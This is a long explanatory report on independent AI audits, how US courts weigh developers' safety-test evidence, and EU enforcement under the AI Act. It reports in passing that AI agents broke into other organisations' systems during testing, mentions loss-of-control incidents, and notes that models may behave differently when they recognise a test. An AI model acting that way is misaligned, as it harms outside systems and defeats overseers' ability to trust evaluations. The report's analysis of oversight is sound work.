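A pollution reading has a unit and a legal limit, so a back-checker can measure the same chimney with the same instrument. Two competent AI evaluators can disagree because they used different test harnesses or definitions of harm, so a gap between their results would be little evidence of dishonesty. Back-checks would work best on the parts of an AI audit that a second person can repeat exactly, such as grading saved answers.

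Suppose an auditor wrongly passes 5 harmful answers among the 300, and a second team regrades a random 60. The second team has about a 68% chance of seeing at least one of the five. If the auditor wrongly passes only one harmful answer, the chance falls to 20%, but over ten such audits it rises to 89%. Such back-checks therefore deter auditors more when they expect to do many audits. Gujarat had hundreds of plants to audit, while the European Code's safety chapter may cover only 5 to 15 companies.

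Random assignment also works only if several auditors could do the same job. An expert on cyberattacks can't take over a biology audit, and only a handful of groups may be able to do either kind. A regulator could draw at random from a shortlist for each subject, but if the shortlist has only two auditors, the developer has an even chance of getting the one it prefers.

Gujarat's reforms also addressed false reporting, but an honest AI auditor can still reach the wrong conclusion if the tests are weak or its access is poor. Paying the auditor from a central fund would not improve the tests. Gujarat introduced its changes as a package, so the main comparison can't show how much each contributed. CalMatters's list of California's November proposals includes the possibility of assigning auditors, but not back-checks or central payment.

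Even so, a regulator could try much of this cheaply by assigning the auditor, collecting the fee from the developer, and having a second evaluator regrade a random sample of the answers. If it first introduced these steps in randomly chosen audits, it would also learn whether they work for AI.

### Objections to compulsory independent checks

The Business Software Alliance argues that a state scheme is premature. Methods still differ with the type of system and the risk, and a government label might favour some of them before anyone knows which are best. Few people are qualified to do the checking, and the independence rules make the shortage worse by excluding those who recently worked for a developer.

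Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and joint teams, so that no single auditor needs every skill, and tiered accreditation with separate endorsements for specialities. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that inspects American accounting firms. Governments could start with the few most advanced companies, where the need is greatest. It seems reasonable to accept some former employees as auditors if they disclose their ties and somebody else writes the conclusions. But if nobody else does the checking, developers end up checking themselves, and a shortage of auditors is a poor reason to allow that.

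The cost of an audit can be a greater obstacle for a nonprofit auditor than for a large developer. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) notes that METR's investigation of OpenAI required roughly $400,000 in model use. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the level at which SB 53's heavier duties begin, that is 0.08% of annual revenue. The same sum is very large for a nonprofit, which may have to accept it from the developer. The cost is therefore a better reason to create a fund that neither the developer nor the auditor controls than to forgo audits. Smaller developers may need lighter checks.

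The Alliance's third complaint is that California could drift from international standards, leaving companies with a different audit for each place. The risk is real because the European Union, California and Illinois are all writing rules. SB 813 reduces it by directing the agency to align with existing standards as far as practicable and to accept work done for substantially similar requirements. Mondaq cautions that such work doesn't count automatically, because somebody has to compare the two sets of requirements first.

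More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators, and nearly 30 countries backed a joint call for independent evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Jurisdictions should find it easier to share rules on independence than rules on testing, because a financial tie means much the same in the EU as in California.

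The Alliance prefers risk management programmes and impact assessments over third-party audits. Companies in other fields already use these programmes and assessments, which can help a company find its own problems. But the company carries them out itself, so an outsider still has to check the results.

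## How experts challenge test results in court

Suppose a chatbot user hurts somebody by following the model's instructions, and the victim sues the developer in a US federal court. The developer argues that the model gave no harmful answers to 300 test requests. Before a jury hears this evidence, the victim's lawyers can demand the files behind it, object to the test report, and ask the judge to exclude the expert who will explain the report. If the judge allows the testimony, they can cross-examine the expert.

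### Getting the files

Discovery is the stage before trial when each side must answer questions under oath and hand over relevant documents that the other requests. It can cover most of the records an outsider needs, including transcripts, the code used to run the tests, discarded runs and messages between staff. Requests must be proportionate to the case, so a judge who orders the developer to produce all 300 transcripts may still refuse a demand for records of every test the company has ever run.

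The developer will usually ask for a protective order, which limits who may see its trade secrets and what they may do with them. Judges often restrict the most sensitive material to outside lawyers and experts, which largely resolves the trade-secret objection. But an expert who finds a serious danger in the files may not be free to tell the public.

Legal privilege can be a bigger obstacle. If the company's lawyers commissioned a test to prepare for a lawsuit, the company may be able to withhold the results. It can't withhold the underlying facts, though, so an engineer still has to answer when a lawyer asks how many runs the team threw away.

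Discovery also applies to the plaintiff's expert. According to Scarinci Hollenbeck's *Rule 26 Expert Discovery* (2026), the federal rules protect an expert's draft reports and most conversations with lawyers, but not the facts or data the expert considered. Those may include the expert's prompts to an AI model. In a Connecticut case against Shell Oil, a magistrate judge ordered the plaintiff to hand over an expert's prompts because they were part of her method. The order is on hold while the district judge reviews it.

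Such prompts can be embarrassing. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes a Texas case over a fatal explosion, in which an engineer testifying for 3M handed over about 350 pages of ChatGPT history during his deposition without a court order. The history included a request to show how 3M was "0% at fault". The jury put 30% of the fault on 3M, though nobody can tell how much the prompts contributed. An expert who uses an AI model to regrade the 300 answers should write the grading instructions expecting the other side to read them, and should save them.

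### Who can use the developer's report

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that what it says is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine whoever made the statement. A developer's system card is hearsay if the developer offers it to prove that the model gave no harmful answers.

If the plaintiff offers the same card against the developer, the federal rules don't treat it as hearsay, because it is an opposing party's statement. The hearsay rule protects a party's chance to cross-examine whoever made a statement, and a company doesn't need that protection from its own statements. The same is true of statements employees made about matters within their jobs while they worked for the developer. A message in which a tester raised concerns with a manager could therefore reach the jury more easily than the polished report.

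The developer has other ways to get its results admitted as evidence. It can call the engineer who ran the test to testify, or argue that the saved results are business records, which a company makes routinely as part of its work. That argument is stronger for automatic logs than for a report written for publication, and the judge can still exclude a record that looks untrustworthy. The developer can also offer the report only to show what managers had read before they approved the release. This could help show that the developer took reasonable care, but it wouldn't prove that the results were correct.

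Similar problems came up in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers limited what OpenAI's witnesses could say about Sam Altman's brief dismissal as chief executive. They could say that the company had consulted lawyers, but not that a prominent law firm had carried out an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied, because that would have required "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". She also excluded press releases about two attorneys general's decisions not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, because they were hearsay and nobody from either office was going to testify.

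A developer that tells a jury that independent auditors reviewed its tests could face the same objection. The safest course is to call an auditor who did the review and can answer questions about it.

Plaintiffs have the same hearsay problem with documents that the developer didn't write. Judge Gonzalez Rogers excluded a *Wall Street Journal* article about OpenAI and a former executive's posts about why he had left. She allowed testimony about an article in *The Economist* because the two former board members who wrote it were witnesses. A report by METR or another outside evaluator would probably be hearsay whichever side offered it, unless its author testified or an exception applied.

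### Lawsuits that use the companies' own words

At least one chatbot lawsuit relies on a developer's own test scores. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself allege that GPT-4o got a perfect score on requests for self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with single messages. They also cite a later OpenAI test with longer conversations, in which GPT-4o scored 73.5%.

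The hearsay rule should not exclude either number, because both came from OpenAI. The parents would still need an expert to explain the drop. The later test may have used harder requests as well as longer conversations, and if so, length alone would not explain the whole difference.

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. They rely on predictions in asking the court to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with recent incidents in which AI agents got into outside computer systems, and with warnings from the companies' leaders. These warnings include an estimate by Anthropic's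 Dario Amodei of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly", and Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The published copy has no case number yet, and its claims are still allegations.

The plaintiffs can probably use Amodei's estimate against Anthropic. They can't automatically use it against Google, because an opposing party's statement counts only against the party that made it. The estimate is also his personal judgement about the future, not a measurement of a particular model like the 73.5%, so the plaintiffs would need expert evidence to connect it to the danger of a particular product.

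This case is in a state court, so California's rules of evidence apply. They are broadly similar on these points, but make it harder to use an ordinary employee's statement against the company. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI is also in a state court. In September, Florida asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that motion was still pending in November. Hindustan Times reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. A judge who granted that request would have to decide what test result could show that a model shares those values.

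### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

An engineer can testify as an ordinary witness that she sent a model 300 requests and a grader flagged none of the answers. If she adds that the model therefore rarely gives harmful help, she is giving an expert opinion, and Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence applies.

The rule requires a qualified expert. Since an amendment in December 2023, it has also stated that the side offering the expert must show the judge that each of four things is more likely than not:

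- The expert's knowledge will help the jury.
- The testimony is based on sufficient facts or data.
- The testimony is the product of reliable principles and methods.
- The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that many courts had been treating these requirements as questions about how much weight the jury should give the testimony. A judge who doubts that 300 requests are enough data to support the expert's opinion should now settle that before the expert testifies.

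To judge whether a method is reliable, federal courts often start with five factors from the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. Here is how they might apply to the 300 requests:

| Factor | The developer's expert | The plaintiff's expert |
|---|---|---|
| Can other people test the method? | Anyone with the requests and the model can repeat the test | The company kept the requests secret and has withdrawn the model |
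| Peer review and publication | Researchers have published many refusal tests | Nobody outside the company reviewed these requests, and published tests can have serious faults |
| Known or potential error rate | The upper bound on the failure rate is about 1% | That assumes unrelated requests and an accurate grader, which nobody has checked |
| Standards that control how it is done | The company followed a written plan with a fixed pass mark | The company wrote the plan itself, and could choose any harness and grader |
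| General acceptance among experts | All the leading companies use refusal tests | Experts accept them for comparing models, but not as proof of safety |

The third factor concerns the *method's* error rate, which can be confused with the *model's*. The 1% is a limit on how often the model gives a harmful answer, so an expert who gives only that figure hasn't addressed the third factor. The method's error rate is how often a test like this would pass a model that it should fail. If one harmful answer in 200 requests is unacceptable, a model with exactly that rate would still pass about 22% of the time.

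Judges don't count up the factors, and they can use others that suit the case better. An opinion also doesn't have to be right to be admissible. In the Musk case, OpenAI and its co-defendant Microsoft objected to a damages expert who attributed 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the issue was whether his method was unreliable or had too little data behind it, not whether she agreed with him, and she found that he had explained the estimate adequately. A judge who takes that approach would probably admit testimony from a statistician who sets out the assumptions behind the 1% bound, but might not admit testimony that the model is "safe".

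### The analytical gap

The strongest objection to the word "safe" comes from the Supreme Court's 1997 decision in *General Electric v. Joiner*. Robert Joiner, an electrician, blamed his lung cancer partly on PCBs, toxic chemicals in the equipment he worked on. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed cancer after injections of massive doses. Joiner was an adult whose exposure was far smaller, and the mice had a different kind of cancer. The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion, and that an expert can't fill the gap just by vouching for the conclusion.

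In the example, the data are 300 answers to requests that the developer wrote. The proposed opinion is that the model is safe for millions of people, some of whom will rephrase a request until it works. Like the mouse studies, the test could be perfectly accurate and still not support that opinion. The expert would have a much better chance with the narrower opinion that this version rarely gives harmful help in response to single messages like those tested. But that may not help the developer much if the user in the lawsuit had a conversation that lasted weeks.

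The plaintiff's expert faces the same problem. If she sends the model 300 new requests and gets ten harmful answers, she can say that its safeguards sometimes fail. She needs more evidence to say that they failed in this user's conversation, and still more to say that the failure caused the injury.

### Stuart Russell in Musk v. OpenAI

The dispute over Stuart Russell's testimony shows how a judge can let in part of an AI expert's evidence and exclude the rest. Musk's lawyers hired Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has studied AI for nearly 50 years, to explain AI's risks. OpenAI asked the judge to exclude him. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* reports that the motion called his views "dystopian" and "speculative".

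Russell offered four opinions. Gonzalez Rogers admitted the first three: that AI is a powerful technology, that it carries substantial risks without further work on understanding and controlling it, and that companies have strong incentives to pursue human-level AI despite those risks. OpenAI objected that the third rested only on his word. She replied that he had long experience in the field and had cited evidence of massive private investment.

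The judge excluded Russell's fourth opinion, that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody dealt with them adequately. At the hearing, according to Local News Matters, OpenAI's lawyer said Russell had no scientific basis for putting the risk of an existential disaster at 1 to 3 percent a year. Musk's lawyers answered that Russell had only cited industry leaders' estimates, not adopted them. That answer may have hurt their case, because an expert can't merely repeat other people's statements. The judge added that the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed the opinion's value so far as it relied on unsupported probabilities.

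Musk's lawyers tried again on 30 April, shortly before Russell testified. "He can testify to the risks I've found credible," the judge told them, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026).

Critics called OpenAI's position hypocritical because Altman and Russell had both signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That is a fair criticism of OpenAI's public statements, but Altman's signature doesn't provide the missing method for calculating a probability.

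Courts may still admit evidence about catastrophic risk in other cases. This case was about a charity's promises, and AP reports that the judge told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." In a case about those risks, the evidence would be more relevant, and an expert could present his own analysis. Gonzalez Rogers let Russell testify although he had no opinion on OpenAI's specific safety practices, but an expert who claims that a particular model is defective will usually have to examine that model or its test records.

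### Cross-examination

When Russell did testify, OpenAI's lawyers got him to confirm that he was not assessing the company's structure or its specific safety policies, according to Punto Informatico's *L'unico esperto AI di Musk al processo avverte sui pericoli dell'AGI*. They could challenge his evidence by showing the jury that it had little to do with OpenAI, without having to prove him wrong about AI.

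The victim's lawyers could do the same with the developer's expert in the example. They would start with facts that the expert can't dispute because they are in the company's files:

- All 300 requests were single messages, although the user in this case sent thousands.
- They came from 30 templates.
- The team ran the test on a version with stricter filters than the one the user had.
- Nobody checked the grader's marks by hand.

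The plaintiff's lawyers would then ask the opposing expert which conclusions still hold. The plaintiff's expert usually prepares these questions, because a lawyer may not know that the 30 templates matter.

The developer's lawyers can ask the plaintiff's expert how many requests she tried before she found ten that worked, and whether she threw any results away. They can also ask about her fee. Russell charged $5,000 an hour, and jurors may trust an expert less if she earns that much. But a high fee is weak evidence of bias when both sides pay their experts similar rates.

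Cross-examination works best on a specific, documented weakness, because without records the expert can dismiss every suggested flaw as hypothetical.

### Experts appointed by the court

When two paid experts contradict each other, the judge can appoint a third under Rule 706. The judge may choose the expert and define the task after giving the parties a chance to object. Both sides can question the expert before and during the trial and still call their own witnesses. In most civil cases, the parties pay the fee in shares that the judge sets.

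Judges rarely appoint their own experts. They may prefer to leave the evidence to the parties, or may not see the need for an expert until shortly before the trial. In the 1990s, a federal judge overseeing thousands of lawsuits about silicone breast implants appointed four scientists to review the research. They took about two years and found no good evidence that the implants caused the diseases in question.

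For the 300 requests, a court-appointed expert's task could be much smaller. She could regrade the saved answers, write 300 new requests under the protective order, and report both results. Jurors may trust her more than the other experts because neither side chose her, so a mistake could do more damage. The judge should therefore ask about her ties to AI companies and let both sides see her data.

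### Proposed Rule 707

Proposed federal Rule 707, which often comes up in discussions of AI evidence, would rarely apply to a developer's test report because it covers evidence that an AI system *produces*. A typical example is a facial recognition match that a police officer presents without knowing how the software works. An expert who relies on AI has to show under Rule 702 that it is reliable, but that rule doesn't clearly apply when no expert testifies. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an abstract in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives a more extreme example. No evidence rule squarely stops an officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant did it.

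A test report is evidence about an AI system, and it doesn't raise the Rule 707 problem. People designed the test and drew the conclusion, and Rule 702 already covers the expert who defends that conclusion. Transcripts of the model's answers don't raise the problem either, because the plaintiff offers a harmful answer to show that the model gave it, whether or not the answer is true.

The two kinds of evidence overlap when an AI model grades the test. If the developer offered the grader's 300 marks through a technician who couldn't explain how the grader worked, it would be relying on an AI system's judgement without an expert, and Rule 707 would matter.

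The rule is not in force and may never be. The committee published a first draft for comment in August 2025. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* lists the main objections, including that the draft could cover routine evidence such as location data and that it would favour parties who could afford technical experts. In May 2026 the committee declined to recommend the rule and rewrote it. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence, but the judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

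At the committee's expert panels in October, speakers struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" evidence from the output of ordinary software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By early November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

### Breath tests and DNA software

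Courts have much more experience with company-run tests of forensic software, which helps police measure the alcohol in a driver's breath or link a suspect to a DNA sample. Like AI developers, the makers of this software have usually tested it themselves and treated its code as a trade secret.

In *State v. Chun* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court considered the Alcotest, a breath-testing device made by Draeger. Experts for both sides examined its source code and disagreed about the code's quality, but the review found an error that could produce a wrong result when police took a third breath sample. The court accepted the device on several conditions, including a correction for that error.

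Ten years later, the same court rejected Alcotest results from devices that police had calibrated without a required thermometer check, which affected more than 20,000 tests. Reviewing the code could not have revealed that problem, just as reviewing a model's code would not show that the testers had used the wrong settings.

*State v. Pickett* (2021) concerned TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a DNA mixture points to a particular person. Its maker, Cybergenetics, offered to let the defence read the code under strict conditions, such as taking notes by hand. At ten lines an hour, a full-time reader would have needed eight and a half years to read the roughly 170,000 lines. A New Jersey appeals court granted the defence access under a protective order that would allow a meaningful review. The court noted that outsiders had found faults in similar programs, and it did not accept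 the existing validation studies as a substitute for independent scrutiny.

A federal appeals court took a more favourable view of developers' studies in *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021). The case involved STRmix, a competing program. STRmix had calculated that the DNA on a gun was 49 million times more likely if Gissantaner had contributed to the mixture than if he had not. The trial judge appointed two experts and then excluded the result, but the appeals court reversed her decision. It cited more than 50 peer-reviewed articles and held that the peer review factor does not require independent authors.

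In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists who advise the US president, published *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. PCAST did not object to developers testing their own methods, but said that other groups also had to test them before anyone could call them scientifically valid. It considered programs like STRmix reliable for three-person mixtures only if the person in question had contributed at least 20% of the DNA, and Gissantaner's share was about 7%.

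PCAST also wanted courts to hear the 95% upper bound on an error rate. In an FBI study, fingerprint examiners made false matches at a rate of one in 604 comparisons, but PCAST put the upper bound at one in 306. By the same reasoning, the jury in the example should hear "up to about 1%" as well as "none in 300".

The two 2021 decisions may be consistent. *Pickett* was about whether the defence could examine the software before the judge ruled on it, while *Gissantaner* was about whether the evidence was good enough to admit. A court could follow both by giving the plaintiff's expert full access to the developer's test and then admitting the result. Courts don't have to follow PCAST's standard, which was for scientific validity, but it is still a good reason to give more weight to a finding that outsiders have replicated.

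### Where the comparison with AI models fails

Forensic software is easier to check than an AI safety evaluation. A laboratory can mix alcohol and water to a known strength, or DNA from three known people, and see whether the program gets the right answer. Nobody can prepare a sample of "harmful help" with the same certainty, because people disagree about what counts. A breath-testing device also runs one version of its software for years, while a chatbot may change several times before a case reaches trial.

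Reading the code is also less useful for AI than for TrueAllele. People wrote TrueAllele's 170,000 lines, so an expert can look for mistakes in them. A language model's behavior depends mostly on its weights, which are billions of numbers, and nobody can predict its answers by reading them. *Pickett* therefore supports letting an expert test the model more than it supports handing over a copy of the weights. An expert can still read the code of the harness and the grader, which people wrote.

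Users can also search for a model's weak points, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Laboratories validating a DNA program don't have to account for either problem.

Finally, the validation studies in the forensic cases supported a measurement of something else, such as a driver's breath, while in the chatbot case the developer's test result is itself the disputed measurement. The 50 articles about STRmix described a tool that many laboratories used in much the same way, but 50 articles about refusal tests in general would show little about whether the 300 requests in this particular test were any good.

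### England and the Horizon convictions

England shows what can happen when a court trusts a computer whose records the defence can't see. Until 2000, anyone relying on a computer record in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works properly unless there is evidence otherwise.

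The Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, built by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office often prosecuted the person who ran it. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon. In 2019, the High Court found that the system had contained bugs that could make it show such shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by legislation in 2024.

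Seema Misra's trial in 2010 shows why access to records matters to an expert. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for Horizon data. Her expert suggested several ways the system might have gone wrong, but without the full records he couldn't show that any of them had happened. A Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution, and the jury convicted her. In 2013, a barrister advising the Post Office concluded that the engineer had known of bugs that he had not disclosed to the courts.

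Because of the presumption, defendants needed evidence of a fault to challenge the computer, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. The Post Office added to the problem by failing to disclose evidence it had. A plaintiff who can't get a developer's discarded test runs is in a similar position.

The Ministry of Justice began reviewing the presumption for criminal cases in January 2025. In its call for evidence, the ministry suggested treating software-generated evidence differently from routine digital material, such as text messages and photographs.

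Any new rule should also distinguish between a computer that works as designed and one that gives the right answer. An English court might reasonably presume that the developer's software saved all 300 answers correctly, but it should not presume that an AI grader marked them correctly, because a grader can work as designed and still miss a harmful answer.

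## How regulators examine companies' own tests

A court usually sees a developer's test only after somebody has sued, but a regulator can ask for the files without a lawsuit, run its own test and, in the European Union, fine the company. The EU procedure for AI models is only a few months old, and the European Commission has so far publicly taken only the first step. Agencies that regulate drugs, cars and advertising have checked companies' tests for decades, and some of their methods would work for AI models.

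### The European procedure

The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The implementing regulation on evaluations and fines entered into force eight days later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

The AI Office normally starts with a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. It can ask for the documents the company has to keep and anything else it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq. The AI Act's scientific panel can also propose a request if at least a third of its members agree, though the AI Office may refuse, according to the Future of Life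 Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. In the example of the 300 requests, the AI Office could ask for the test records listed earlier.

If the documents aren't enough, the AI Office can use its Article 92 power, described earlier, to evaluate the model itself. It may not have the staff to do this often. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported that about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The AI Office will probably have to rely heavily on outside experts.

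The Commission can take both steps without opening formal proceedings. Before fining the developer, it must send preliminary findings that identify a duty the developer breached, and a bad test result doesn't do that by itself. Suppose the Commission's experts send the model 300 new requests and get ten harmful answers. The AI Act sets no maximum failure rate, so the Commission would have to argue, for example, that the developer's own test fell short of the state of the art or that the developer left a serious risk without adequate safeguards.

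The company then has at least 21 days to reply in writing. It can ask for more time, but the Commission may refuse if a delay would harm the investigation, and may ignore late replies. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, with up to 4,700 characters per page, or roughly 40,000 words in total. Annexes don't count towards the limit if they only supply evidence and are proportionate in length.

Fifty pages should be enough to explain what is wrong with a test, and the transcripts can go in the annexes. The deadline could be a bigger problem, because a developer can rerun the 300 requests in a day but couldn't repeat the eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices described earlier in time. A company that expects to dispute a result of that kind should start its own study before it receives the findings.

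The regulation provides only for written observations, so the company has no right under it to cross-examine the Commission's experts. It can still attack their methods on paper, and for that it needs the Commission's file. The European Commission opens the file only after it has sent its preliminary findings. As noted earlier, the company itself gets redacted copies, while a few named outsiders can see almost everything. These lawyers, economists and technical experts work under several conditions:

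- They can't be the company's employees.
- They can't show the documents to anybody who hasn't signed the terms, including the company's own engineers.
- They have one week after getting access to ask for a version of a document that the company can see, or for access for more outside experts. The Commission grants this only if it is indispensable to the defence.
- If one of them takes a job with the company or a competitor within three years of the end of the investigation, they must tell the Commission.

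In a dispute about an AI test, the one-week limit may matter most. An outside expert could find a suspicious setting in the test harness and need to ask an engineer at the company whether the product uses it. If the file contains thousands of transcripts, the expert may not find the setting until the week is over. The internal documents of the Commission and the scientific panel also normally stay closed. The company may therefore never learn which tests the Commission's staff considered and rejected, although it could be asked to account for its own discarded runs.

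After the company replies, the Commission can close the case, accept binding commitments, or adopt a decision against the company. The Commission can reopen a closed case if its decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, so a developer that avoided a fine because of misleading test results could still be fined later.

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would therefore risk a fine of up to €600 million. The company must have acted intentionally or negligently, so a careful test that turned out to be wrong might not lead to a fine. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose the fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years (longer if a court case suspends it), so companies have good reason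 to keep test files for at least ten years.

The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, normally starting with the General Court. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. EU judges often leave complex technical judgements to the Commission, but they check whether its evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support its conclusion.

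Courts can review a regulator's tests thoroughly. In 2009, the European Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion over rebates to computer makers, relying partly on an economic test of whether an equally efficient rival could have matched them. The General Court found errors in how the Commission had applied the test and annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld that judgment in 2024. An AI company could challenge the Commission's test harness, grader or sample size in the same way. If the case also took 15 years, the model would be out of use long before it ended.

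### Interim measures

In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

A company's own tests could supply that evidence. If a developer's capability evaluation showed that its model gives expert help with a biological weapon, and the developer released the model without the safeguards its own framework requires, the Commission wouldn't have to repeat the evaluation before ordering interim measures. The Commission could also order them if the company's test showed no danger but an outsider had credible evidence of one.

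The low standard of proof seems reasonable, because the damage could be irreversible by the time an investigation ends. But the regulation doesn't limit how long the measures can last or give the company a separate right to reply before they take effect. The general right to be heard in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights may partly provide one, and the company could ask a judge to suspend the measures. Even so, a model kept off the market for six months may be obsolete when it returns, so the Commission should set an end date and say which new test results would lead it to lift the measures early.

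### The first requests

Sources disagree about when the AI Office sent its first requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is much more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents providers and Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had been contacted. The 29th was a Saturday, and AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the AI Act, posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend. The later date may come from her post.

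The AI Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. It also asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays reporting by Euractiv, adds that the office asked what access companies give to outside evaluators and how they follow up on the evaluators' safety recommendations. The question about follow-up is useful because a published evaluation rarely shows whether the company fixed the problems the evaluators found.

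Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of very capable models to evaluate them and try to make them misbehave, but it doesn't mention outside testers. The Code of Practice does, with exceptions. A company that hasn't signed the Code could therefore argue that its own staff's tests are enough. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told journalists in November that the Act obliges these developers to use outside experts, which goes further than its wording.

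The AI Office titled the letters "Simple request for information". In EU competition cases, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it gives a misleading answer. Mondaq describes a similar rule for some AI *systems* that the AI Office supervises, but says that providers of general-purpose *models* can be fined for not replying.

By 9 October, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily and that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Also on 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents and whether people can still monitor the newest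 models, according to the European Commission's page about the panel.

On 6 November, the Commission sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and said that the companies don't always know what their agents are doing. Requests for information can't produce records that a company never made.

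Both companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, an article on the French technology site KultureGeek that seems to be the only source for that date. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has announced no evaluation under Article 92, no preliminary findings and no fine.

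Any case may first have to settle whether the AI Act covers the incidents, because they happened during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Act doesn't apply during testing, but does once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Article 55 supports the Commission's position, because it requires companies to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. The companies can answer that the exemption would mean little if an accident during testing could cancel it. Both readings seem arguable. If the companies' reading prevails, the Commission could lose much of its power over tests of unreleased models, which can be the most dangerous models.

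### Drug trials

Drug companies pay for most trials of their own products, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long had to judge evidence from companies that want a particular result. It uses trial plans filed in advance, raw data and inspections.

A company must send the FDA its protocol, the written plan for a trial, before it tests a new drug on people in the United States. It must also enter most later-stage trials in a public register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. The register shows the main outcome the company plans to measure, so outsiders can see if it later reports a different one.

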